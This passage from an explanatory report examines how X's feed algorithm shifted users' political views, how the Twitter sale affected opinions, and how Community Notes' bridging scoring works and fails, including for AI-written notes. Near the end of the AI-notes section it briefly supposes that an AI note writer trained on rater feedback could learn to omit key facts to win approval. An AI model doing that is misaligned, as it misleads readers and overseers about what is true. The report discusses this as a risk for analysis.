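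This gave them two experiments in one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, they could compare those who switched the algorithm on with those who stayed as they were. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, they could compare those who switched it off with those who kept it. The table gives the results at the end of the seven weeks:

| | Chronological throughout | Switched algorithm on | Algorithmic throughout | Switched algorithm off |
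|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the score for Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 points. It raised the share of people who rejected the criminal investigations into Donald Trump by 5.5 points. The priorities score averages individual scores of 0, a third, two thirds or 1, so the increase does not mean that 4.7% of users adopted a Republican agenda. On an index of all the policy and news questions, people who switched the algorithm on ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

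Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. That comparison included 3,759 people, compared with only 1,206 for switching it on. On the index of all questions, the estimated effect of switching it off was 0.017, with a margin of error, calculated from the p-value, of about 0.045 either way. A reversal as large as the effect of switching the algorithm on would almost certainly have shown up.

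The algorithm changed people's opinions on some current issues, but a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization (how people felt about the other party) did not change in either experiment.

After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave roughly the same answers as people who had been using it all along. If this is more than a coincidence, most of the algorithm's influence on a user may come in the first weeks. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The effect on views of the Trump investigations, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The team asked the policy questions only at the end, so it inferred the change from differences between groups rather than observing it in individuals.

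### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm introduces users to accounts that they then follow. If a user later switches to the chronological feed, posts from these accounts keep appearing there. To see what the algorithm promoted, the team asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both feeds. At the start of the experiment, 784 people ran it, and 599 did at the end.

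| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Even in the algorithmic feed, the average participant saw almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, probably because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The algorithm changed the kinds of accounts people saw more than the balance between left and right, cutting posts from news organisations by more than half and showing more from activists and entertainers.

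People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal accounts or news outlets. As a result, their chronological feeds by the end contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who kept it on.

This explanation could also account for a difference that Gauthier and colleagues note between experiments on Facebook. People who deactivated their accounts in a 2018 experiment became less politically polarized, while changing the order of the feed in 2020 had no such effect. Leaving the platform removes both the ranking and the posts from accounts a person follows.

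The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. A direct test would do that and also remove the newly followed accounts for a random half of the users. New follows are also unlikely to explain the whole effect. Among people who gave their account names, the proportion following any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, less than the rise in the proportion who rejected the Trump investigations. Some people probably changed their views because of posts from accounts they never followed.

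The effect also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Of the political posts they saw, 52.4% were conservative in the chronological feed and 54.2% in the algorithmic one. For Democrats the share rose by more, from 5.4% to 9.3%, but their opinions hardly changed. So the size of the increase in conservative content cannot explain whose opinions changed. Republicans and independents may have been more receptive to this content, or they may have responded to seeing fewer news reports and more activists on their own side.

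### Who chose the chronological feed, and when

The people who switched the algorithm on had previously chosen to leave X's default feed. Users who had made that choice were slightly older than the others, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news.

This self-selection does not bias the comparison between people who switched the algorithm on and people who stayed on the chronological feed, because both groups had chosen the chronological feed and were assigned at random to switch or stay. But it makes the contrast between switching on and switching off harder to interpret, since the two experiments involved different kinds of people. Gauthier and colleagues still found the contrast after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. People who avoid the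 algorithm may also react more strongly to it than the three quarters of users who accept the default. Many of the chronological users had probably used an algorithmic feed before, since Twitter introduced one in 2016, so the experiment was not necessarily their first exposure.

The experiment began about nine months after Musk bought Twitter and ended about ten months before he endorsed Trump. The results therefore cannot be due to his campaigning in 2024, and they do not show how X's feed affected opinions during that campaign. They also do not show that Musk caused the effect, because Twitter's algorithm already amplified the mainstream right in 2020. X has since replaced its ranking system.

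Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the slant came from ranking by engagement, which could favour the left in another country. He therefore describes the effect as a by-product of amplification rather than direct ideological persuasion. That may explain the slant, but users' opinions still moved to the right.

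### Changing how people feel about the other side

Even if X's algorithm left affective polarization unchanged, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that a feed can affect it within a few weeks. *Science* published the study in 2025 under another title. In July and August 2024 they recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and 1,256 of them completed the experiment. A browser extension intercepted each participant's algorithmic feed and reordered the posts before they appeared.

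A language model checked every political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts that showed at least four. About a tenth of what participants normally saw was flagged. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and inserted additional ones for another. Each group had its own control group. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that the team had removed nothing, partly because of concerns about censorship.

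After a week, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more of them rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in these effects between Democrats and Republicans. They compare the size of each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience.

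These estimates are uncertain, and the confidence interval for the effect of seeing fewer hostile posts starts at just 0.15 degrees. The two effects were also oddly similar in size, given that exposure to flagged posts fell by 91% in one group and rose by only 23% in the other. Adding hostile posts may matter more than removing them, or the similarity may be a coincidence. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so they do not know how long the effects lasted.

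The result does not contradict that of Gauthier and colleagues. Switching between X's feeds changes many things, such as the amount of news, entertainment and political content, and it alters hostility much less than removing nine in ten hostile posts does. The measures also differed, because Piccardi and colleagues asked only about warmth towards the other party, not about the gap between feelings towards the two parties.

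*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing people's feeds affects the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own political side and towards the other. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave 9,386 Facebook, Reddit and X users either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, assigned at random. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap by 1.5 degrees, partly because people became cooler towards their own side. A polarization index that also included willingness to be friends with the other side fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

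One alternative feed, which was close to a truth-seeking design, added posts from 95 news organisations that outside experts considered credible. It reduced the polarization index by 0.044 standard deviations. Another, a consensus-seeking design, replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. Its estimated effect was also a reduction, but it was not statistically significant. All five feeds had estimates in the same direction, so the difference in significance is not good evidence that the truth-seeking feed worked better. The added news did not make people measurably better informed, and the people who received it reported worse experiences on the platforms.

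Two studies give companies little reason to fear that calmer feeds would drive users away. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, moving hostile posts down had no measurable effect on likes, reposts or time spent. Stray and colleagues found that people spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook but about 20 seconds more on X. Judging by these results, which come from people on desktop computers, any drop in use is small enough that a platform could accept it if it wanted to.

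### Twitter users before and after the sale

None of these experiments covers the sale of Twitter. The platform's rules, staff, ranking and the people posting on it all changed when the company changed hands, and researchers could not randomly assign Americans to a Twitter with a different owner. *Buying Followers* (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026) instead uses a panel survey from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that regularly questions the same group of Americans. The paper covers 8,362 of these panel members and 145 questions on political and social issues that Pew asked both before and after the sale closed in October 2022.

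The study compared people who had used Twitter every day in May 2021 with everyone else. Defining the groups before Twitter's sale matters because conservatives joined afterwards, so a comparison of the platform's users in 2021 and 2024 would show a move to the right even if no one had changed their mind.

The method is the same difference-in-differences comparison that researchers applied to views of Musk's posts. For each answer, Serlin and Yorgason estimate

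$$Y_{iqt} = \beta\,(D_i \times A_t) + \gamma_{iq} + \delta_{qt} + \varepsilon_{iqt}$$

Here $Y_{iqt}$ is person $i$'s answer to question $q$ in survey $t$, with higher values more conservative. $D_i$ is 1 for daily users and 0 for others, and $A_t$ is 1 for surveys after the sale. The term $\gamma_{iq}$ accounts for how that person usually answers the question, $\delta_{qt}$ accounts for how the country as a whole answered it in that survey, and $\varepsilon_{iqt}$ is the remaining noise. The effect of interest is $\beta$, the additional change among daily users.

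Suppose daily users averaged −0.30 on some question before the sale and −0.22 after it, while everyone else went from 0.10 to 0.14. Both groups moved right, daily users by 0.08 and the others by 0.04, so $\beta$ is 0.04. Daily users would still be well to the left of everyone else.

Serlin and Yorgason's estimates range from about 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations, depending on how they combined the questions and adjusted for respondents' characteristics. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.04 moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51.6th. That is small for one person, but it is about a third of the gap between men and women on these questions, and similar in size to the effect, in the opposite direction, of paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN. Estimates from a separate panel, the American National Election Studies, were somewhat larger. Nyhan and colleagues could not have ruled out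 an effect as small as 0.04 on all of their measures.

Daily users moved right on economic fairness, the war in Ukraine and above all race, but not on climate, where Musk, who runs an electric-car company, is less conservative. Serlin and Yorgason conclude that users broadly moved towards the owner's views. They found no shift on abortion or same-sex relationships, which is consistent with that conclusion, but they also found none on immigration, although Musk posted a great deal against illegal immigration in 2023 and 2024. They point to his support for skilled immigrants, which is a weaker explanation, since his followers saw both messages.

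Serlin and Yorgason checked whether the two groups would have moved in parallel without the sale, and found no sign that daily users had been moving right before it. Heavy users of other social networks did not shift in the same way, and neither did people who resembled Twitter users in age, education and other characteristics but did not use it daily. The results also held in comparisons between people of the same party, race, gender, age group and education.

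The findings on race have another possible explanation. Pew had asked several of those questions only once before the sale, in September 2020, a few months after the murder of George Floyd. Twitter users may have moved further left than other people during that year's protests and then returned to their earlier views. One version of the analysis shows some sign of a leftward drift among Twitter users before the sale. This explanation could not easily account for the shift on Ukraine, because Russia's full-scale invasion began only eight months before the sale closed.

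Gauthier and colleagues also found the shift on Ukraine, in an experiment with different people. Their experiment shows that the feed was a cause, but it cannot show that the sale changed anything. The panel survey shows a change after the sale but cannot separate the effect of the feed from the effects of the restored accounts, the looser rules or the new mix of users. Serlin and Yorgason also cite evidence that Twitter under its previous owners reduced Trump's vote in 2016 and 2020. If so, the platform has influenced users in both political directions, and a right-leaning algorithm was not enough to make its overall influence right-leaning.

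### Users who left

Liberals who had used Twitter before the sale were substantially more likely than conservatives to stop using it, while conservatives were the most likely to start. Serlin and Yorgason see this as a limit on owners' influence. In a statement in King's College London's *Study examines impact of billionaire's social media acquisition on political views* (2026), they say that platforms can persuade users to adopt their wealthy owners' preferences, but that trying to do so drives some users away.

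Serlin and Yorgason found that people who were still using X daily in March 2024 had moved 0.064 standard deviations to the right, while those who had stopped daily use had not moved at all. But leaving was not random, since someone who was becoming more conservative for other reasons would have found X more agreeable and been more likely to stay. Serlin and Yorgason therefore do not claim that quitting protected anyone from persuasion.

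The check may also be weaker than they suggest. The most liberal users were the most likely to leave, but people like them hardly changed their views. Moderate conservatives moved the most, and an owner who wants to persuade them loses little when committed opponents leave. These departures can even help the owner, because fewer people remain to answer conservative posts. But they also reduce the company's advertising revenue and weaken its claim to be everyone's public square, which may matter more to an owner than the lost chance to persuade strong Democrats.

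When liberals leave X for networks such as Bluesky, each platform's users also become more alike politically. Similar sorting occurs in the models where users choose whom to unfollow, but here people leave a whole platform at once. Sorting between platforms was far from complete by March 2024, when the most liberal people still on X were more likely to report seeing mostly liberal content than mostly conservative content.

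Sorting of this kind could later increase hostility. Serlin and Yorgason report that Democrats who stopped using X daily became cooler towards the Republican Party, while those who continued did not. They suggest that the Democrats who stopped moved to places with fewer opposing views. The estimate is small, about 0.06 standard deviations, and is significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. The survey did not record where people went, and anger at Musk could have caused both the drop in use and the cooler feelings.

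### One-sided persuasion or two camps?

Some X users moved to the right, strong Democrats stayed about where they were, and neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Serlin and Yorgason found liberals moving further left on the issues. This looks more like persuasion in one direction than polarization, which should have moved conservatives right and liberals left.

Persuading only one of two groups can still increase the disagreement between them. Suppose Republicans and independents together average 0.50 on a scale of conservatism and Democrats average −0.50. If the Republicans and independents move right by 0.12 and no Democrat changes, a survey would show the gap growing from 1.00 to 1.12. Ranking posts by agreement between opposed users might not prevent this if one side's activists can win over independents with posts that the other side merely ignores.

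Feelings about the parties look more like polarization. In Serlin and Yorgason's main data, Republicans who had used Twitter daily became noticeably more favourable to their own party after the sale, and Democrats moved slightly the other way. The feed may not be the reason, because Republicans who stopped using Twitter daily shifted almost as much as those who continued, at least before adjusting for their characteristics. Gauthier and colleagues found no such movement over seven weeks. Serlin and Yorgason also found no change, on average, in favourability towards the parties or in which party's presidential candidate people planned to vote for.

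## Community Notes: publishing what opposed raters agree on

For one of their test feeds, Stray and colleagues had a language model guess which posts both Republicans and Democrats would value. X asks people a similar question about corrections to posts through its Community Notes programme. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X shows a note to everyone under the post if enough contributors from what it calls "different points of view" rate it as helpful.

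The programme began in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch. It became Community Notes in November 2022 and spread to other countries over the next two years. X publishes the code, the notes and the ratings, so outsiders can check the programme's decisions, which they cannot do for the For You feed. *Request a Note* (2025) reports that rerunning the public code on the public data gave 99.7% of notes the same status as on X.

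### How X scores a note

X originally showed a note if at least 84% of its raters marked it helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). If 90% of a note's raters were on the left, they could therefore get it published even if every rater on the right objected.

On 28 February 2022 X replaced this rule with bridging. The method is matrix factorization, a technique that film services have used to predict how a customer will rate a film. X codes the ratings as 1 (Helpful), 0.5 (Somewhat Helpful) and 0 (Not Helpful) and predicts each of them as

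$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat{r}_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The rater intercept $i_u$ is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, so their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for lenient raters and shared viewpoints. X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, a threshold that both Bertani and colleagues and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) still give.

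Take a mean of 0.1, raters whose own intercepts are all 0, and two camps with factors of +1 and −1. Note A has an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0. Note B has an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.8. If 70% of raters belong to the +1 camp, the predictions are:

| | +1 camp | −1 camp | Average | Intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Note B | 1.10 | −0.50 | 0.62 | 0.20 | No |

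(Some predictions fall outside the range 0 to 1 because the formula only adds up terms.) Note B has the higher average because the camp that likes it is large.

Software, rather than staff at X, sets these numbers for each note by searching for the values that best reproduce the recorded ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty rates as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. Much of the bridging comes from the heavier penalty on intercepts.

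Suppose everyone who has rated a note so far is in the +1 camp, and all of them marked it helpful. With a mean of 0.1, the intercept and the factor have to supply the remaining 0.9 between them. The cheapest way to do this minimises

$$0.15\, i_n^2 + 0.03\, f_n^2 \quad \text{with} \quad i_n + f_n = 0.9$$

In the solution, the factor is five times as large as the intercept, so $f_n = 0.75$ and $i_n = 0.15$. The note stays hidden because its intercept is below 0.40, and a thousand more favourable ratings from the same camp would not change that. If the −1 camp also starts to approve, a large factor no longer fits, because it would predict low ratings from that camp. The intercept rises instead and can pass the threshold.

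The scoring model has no measure of truth and does not analyze the note, the post or the source, so a false note that both camps liked would get a high intercept. Facts affect the outcome only if raters check them and are willing to act on what they find.

The software also receives no information about anyone's politics, and infers the scale of viewpoints from who agrees with whom. To find out what this scale measures, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. They estimated users' political leanings in 13 countries from the members of parliament each user followed, and compared these with the inferred positions. In the United States, the scale roughly matches the left-right divide. About 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fall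 on one side of zero, and about 95% of those on posts by Democratic members fall on the other. In Japan and Brazil, the scale also reflects how much people distrust elites and institutions.

X uses only one such scale. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X writes in its documentation that it does this "to avoid overfitting" (a more complex model might fit accidents in the data) and that it expects to add dimensions as the data grow. With a single scale, a note can count as bridging because left and right agree on it, even if it divides people in some other way.

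The new rule may also have changed how people rate. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply split into two camps, including among those active in both periods. But contributors also became harsher, with the share of negative interactions rising from 32% to 39%. One possible reason is that contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict, and spotting a flaw in a bad note takes less work than verifying a good one. The study has no control group, and the pool of contributors was growing, so the rule may not have caused either change.

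### How often the agreement is right

Notes that opposed raters agree on are usually accurate, at least on the subjects researchers have checked. Matthew Allen and colleagues examined 205 displayed notes about COVID-19 vaccines for a 2024 paper in *JAMA* and judged 97.5% entirely accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research in which the ratings of politically balanced groups of ordinary people correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers.

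Condorcet's theorem explains this poorly because it assumes that raters judge independently, and raters in the same camp hardly do. A better explanation is that an opponent's approval carries more weight than an ally's.

Raters also rely on experts. Only 3.5% of proposed notes link to a professional fact-check, but 21.3% of those reach Helpful status, compared with 12.0% of notes overall. The rate rises to 26.9% when the model places the note's writer on the right, possibly because raters on the left already trust the source and raters on the right trust the writer. A consensus-seeking system can therefore depend on truth-seeking institutions that many of its users distrust.

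Evidence on whether bridging itself improved the notes is weak. Bertani and colleagues asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the change and 80 from after it. The later notes averaged 28.8, against 15.5 for the earlier ones, but with so few notes the difference could be due to chance.

Measuring the accuracy of displayed notes also misses the false posts that never get one. A newsletter now published by Indicator, which covers digital deception, examined a sample of posts with proposed notes from Election Day 2024. Only 29% of the posts that made a checkable claim carried a note rated helpful. A third of the helpful notes were on posts without a checkable claim.

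### What the threshold leaves out

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12% of the notes that call a post misleading reach Helpful status and 3% are marked Not Helpful. The remaining 85% stay undecided and hidden, because either too few people rated them or the raters were divided.

Notes about elections do worse than others. The table compares them with all notes from the same weeks, from a month before each election to a week after it:

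| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes that report scams, fraud or impersonation, the figure is 39%. No political camp defends a fake cryptocurrency giveaway, so raters' viewpoints explain little of how they vote, and their approval raises the note's intercept. A note about an election rumour may have equally good evidence but get a large factor and a small intercept.

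Prominent political accounts benefit from this. Among posts with at least one proposed note, only 3% of Musk's and fewer than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's presidential campaign account ended up with a visible note.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system leaves polarizing content under-moderated by design, "regardless of [its] factuality". But they did not check whether the hidden notes were accurate, and some of the gap may exist because people write worse notes about politics. A note that calls a politician's opinion misleading, for example, should stay hidden. Separating bad notes from good notes that one camp refuses to accept requires a case in which the facts are beyond reasonable dispute.

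### The Los Angeles vote count

Los Angeles held a mayoral primary on 2 June 2026. The following night the Associated Press's automated feed loaded new totals for one group of candidates and, sixty seconds later, for a second group, which included Spencer Pratt, the main conservative challenger. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Posts then claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes and that the count was therefore rigged. Across both updates, Pratt had gained 21,870 votes and the incumbent, Karen Bass, had gained 12,850. Musk boosted accounts that made the claim.

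Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, searched the public data for notes on this claim. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026), she counts 60 notes, none of which X displayed, on 29 posts that together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said the claim was false, and many linked to the county's official results. Eight argued it was true.

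The accurate notes received plenty of ratings, but an independent dashboard classified nearly all of them as deadlocked. Raters remained divided even though the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, who worked for Trump's Justice Department, had reviewed the county's records and called the claim false.

In the formula, these notes behave like note B. Each note needs a high intercept of its own, so writing fifty of them doesn't help if the same camp rejects every one. DiResta describes this as a veto for whichever side wants to believe a claim. An accurate note can fail this way even if most of its raters approve of it.

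DiResta chose the case because the system had failed, so the case cannot show how often it fails. An unbalanced group of raters may also have contributed, though this is a smaller problem. Most people who rate a note came across the post, so a rumour that circulates on one side may not attract raters from the other. X could reduce this problem by inviting people who had not seen the post to rate the note.

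A broader count before the midterm elections in November suggests that Los Angeles was not an isolated case. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, looked for posts on X that repeated false claims about the elections. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 13 of them carried a note and 93.1% did not. NewsGuard also found at least four such claims in Musk's posts, all without notes. NewsGuard's staff decided which claims were false, whereas Community Notes does not rely on experts of this kind.

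X could show more of these corrections by lowering the threshold. At 0.20, note B would appear, but so would many notes that one camp likes because they are unfair to the other. Like the weight on a reply, the threshold and the penalties that divide approval between intercept and factor are part of X's editorial stance.

### Notes that appear and then disappear

X keeps collecting ratings after it displays a note, and it removes the note if its score falls too far. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that X later removed 30.2% of them.

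Displaying a note seems to attract more partisan raters. Ratings rose by 39% as soon as a note appeared, and by 90% for notes that X later removed. Contributors whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more favourable, while those with opposite records became less favourable, and the gap between the two groups widened most on the notes that were later removed. X was more likely to remove notes on posts about health or politics, and on posts by verified users or accounts with many followers. Notes on science and the economy were more likely to stay up.

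Chuai and colleagues conclude that partisan or strategic rating, rather than poor quality, removes most of these notes. When they reran the scoring without the ratings from the writers' opponents, about 8% of the ratings around the time of display, the helpfulness scores of the removed notes rose the most.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A bridging system is meant to give extra weight to a writer's opponents, and leaving them out will raise the score of nearly any one-sided note, good or bad. Most raters approved of the removed notes, but bridging is designed to overrule a lopsided majority. The first few raters may have been unusually friendly, and later raters may have corrected their mistake. Opponents turned against notes that cited high-quality sources, which supports the partisan explanation, but the study did not check whether the removed notes were accurate.

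*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) shows that a small group of contributors supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings and is much more polarized than the rest. The "different points of view" behind a note may therefore mostly be those of committed partisans on each side. If so, their agreement is more impressive when it happens, but it happens less often.

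### Republicans' posts get more notes

Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand found in a 2025 paper in *PNAS* that Community Notes had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They found no surplus of Republicans among X's users that could explain the difference. These results may disappoint conservatives who expected the system to be gentler on them than professional fact-checkers.

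Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data support the same conclusion. Of the American posts that had attracted a proposed note, 58% came from right-leaning accounts. Notes became visible on 12.9% of these posts and 8.3% of those from left-leaning accounts. These figures imply that right-leaning accounts had about 2.1 times as many posts with visible notes. But the researchers could only examine posts that still existed, and users had deleted a third of the posts with visible notes. If people on the left delete such posts more readily, the true gap is smaller.

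Biased raters on the left could not easily produce this result alone, because a note also needs approval from the other side. This is an advantage over fact-checkers' verdicts, which conservatives can dismiss as the work of liberals. But writers choose which posts to annotate without the bridging rule, and research cited by Chuai and colleagues shows that they mostly pick posts by people they disagree with. If left-leaning writers were more active, more Republican posts would receive proposed notes. Republicans may also post more about politics, or reach more people who can propose a note. The finding fits well with evidence that pro-Trump users shared more links to low-quality sites in 2020, but the ratio of 2.3 does not measure how much more often Republicans are wrong.

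### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI programs that propose notes, but human volunteers still do all the rating. In the first seven months, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of notes by humans. On political subjects, it displayed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes.

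The comparison slightly favors the AI writers because they can only submit notes that call a post misleading. About 18% of human notes argue that a post is fine, and X never shows those. If none of these counted as a success, the human rate among the remaining notes would be 8.9 / 0.824 = 10.8%, still well below the AI writers' rate.

The AI writers' success with political notes bears on the dispute over whether polarizing content gets few notes by design. If careful wording and good sources nearly triple the chance that a political note appears, how people write explains some of the shortfall. But the AI writers may also have picked easier political posts, and careful wording doesn't always win support from both sides. About 22,500 of their notes never got a verdict. By R Street's classification, 7,040 of these simply lacked ratings, and the system blocked the rest because their support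 came too heavily from one side.

Human raters most often object that an AI note is unnecessary. For example, one note correctly stated that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that raters have also kept AI notes with plain errors from appearing, including notes that wrongly disputed the date of a protest video or called Trump a "private citizen".

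DiResta built an AI note writer for the midterms, but many state and local government websites block automated visitors, according to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). If an election official posts an explanation of an incident on one of these sites, the bot has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it somewhere the bot can read. Reading posts on X also costs money.

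X does not have that last problem, and it has become the largest writer of notes on its own platform. In May 2026, Indicator reported that eight AI contributors were producing half of all visible notes. X's engineers then described their own program, the Community Writer, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), and reported that it wrote 52% of the notes shown. In September, six accounts that X runs with this program wrote 55% of the notes shown, according to *Briefing* (DiResta and two colleagues at Indicator, 2026).

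Miller and colleagues stress that users, not the platform or an AI, decide which notes appear, and they have released the program's code. They report that AI writers had raised the daily number of displayed notes by 86%. They also calculate that in June the Community Writer produced half of the displayed notes with only 22% of all ratings, which matters because volunteers' time is the scarcest resource in the system.

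DiResta replies that Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from X but has handed much of that power back. The raters can stop X from publishing a slanted note, but they cannot make the Community Writer draft a note on a post it has skipped. In June the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes, of which about 3,600 ended up on posts, so most of the selection happened before or without a verdict from the raters. An owner could adjust it to produce fewer corrections on some subject, and the bridging rule would not reveal the change. Human writers could fill the gap, but their notes would compete for ratings in a queue where 88% of notes are waiting for a verdict. There is no evidence that X has done this.

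A less obvious risk is that training could teach the Community Writer to leave out key facts. X trains and steers it with feedback from raters, so it should get better at writing notes that both camps accept. On most subjects that means using clear language and good sources, but on a divisive one, omission may be the easiest way to win approval.

### Coordinated rating

A system that relies on volunteers is vulnerable to coordinated voting. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that lost its Helpful status about a day after a large account asked its subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. The appeal may not have been the cause, since many notes lose their status without one. In February 2025 Musk complained that governments and traditional media were gaming Community Notes and said X would fix this. Critics said he was reacting to notes he disliked.

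Bridging gives some protection, because the model treats a group that always votes alike as a single camp, which cannot raise a note's intercept alone. It is less useful against people who want to bring a note down. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists several other defences that X has added. The software searches for cliques of contributors who rate the same notes in the same way. It also estimates which notes are likely to change status, and waits for more ratings before confirming that a new note is helpful.

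X also ignores raters whose votes diverge systematically from the eventual consensus. This removes vandals and careless voters, but it can also remove people who were right when most others were wrong. In Zollman's model of scientists, a community needs a few such people to find its mistakes. The filter makes the system more stable but may make shared errors harder to correct.

### The case for notes over expert labels

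The best defence of Community Notes is that a correction only helps if people believe it. In a 2019 survey, about half of Americans said fact-checkers were biased, and far more Republicans than Democrats thought so. A submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that people across the political spectrum seem to trust the notes, often including users whose own posts have received one. DiResta supports the programme despite the Los Angeles case, because a correction from the crowd can reach people who reject anything official.

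Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in *PNAS* in 2025 that a post's reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared on it. Delay limits the total effect, because much of the audience sees the post before the note appears. In early 2025, half of the notes that became visible did so more than 15 hours after the post.

Crowd authorship may not be the main reason people trust community notes. Chiara Drolsbach, Kirill Solovev and Nicolas Pröllochs showed 1,810 Americans misleading posts with either a bare warning or a community note. Both Democrats and Republicans found the notes more trustworthy, mainly because the notes explained what was wrong. Attributing an explanation to the community instead of to experts made much less difference. If this holds generally, fact-checkers could gain some of the same trust by replacing short labels with explanations.

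Low coverage can outweigh even a large advantage in trust. Suppose an expert label appears on half of all false posts and changes the minds of 10% of the readers who believed them, while a note changes the minds of 30%. The labels then correct 5% of believers overall, and notes do better only if they appear on more than one false post in six. On the midterm claims that NewsGuard tracked, where about 7% of posts had a note, notes would correct roughly 2% of believers. On scams, notes could easily correct more believers than labels do.

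Meta has adopted a version of Community Notes, but its Oversight Board has advised the company that notes cannot replace fact-checking. Many researchers, including Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, would combine the two and leave polarizing subjects to experts. Experts would then label the claims that opposed raters cannot agree on, which are often the claims on which one camp trusts experts least.

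## Grok and Grokipedia: an owner's influence on written answers

Volunteers can reject a Community Note before it appears under a post. X's users can also ask whether a post is accurate by tagging @grok in a reply. Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, then writes an answer that nobody reviews before it appears.

### One text instead of many

A recommender selects posts that other people wrote. Each post carries its author's name, so a reader who sees three posts by Musk in a row can discount them. A direct-answer system (a chatbot, an AI search tool or an AI-written encyclopedia) writes a single text. It may draw on the same posts, but the reader gets the conclusion, perhaps with links, and never sees what the system left out.

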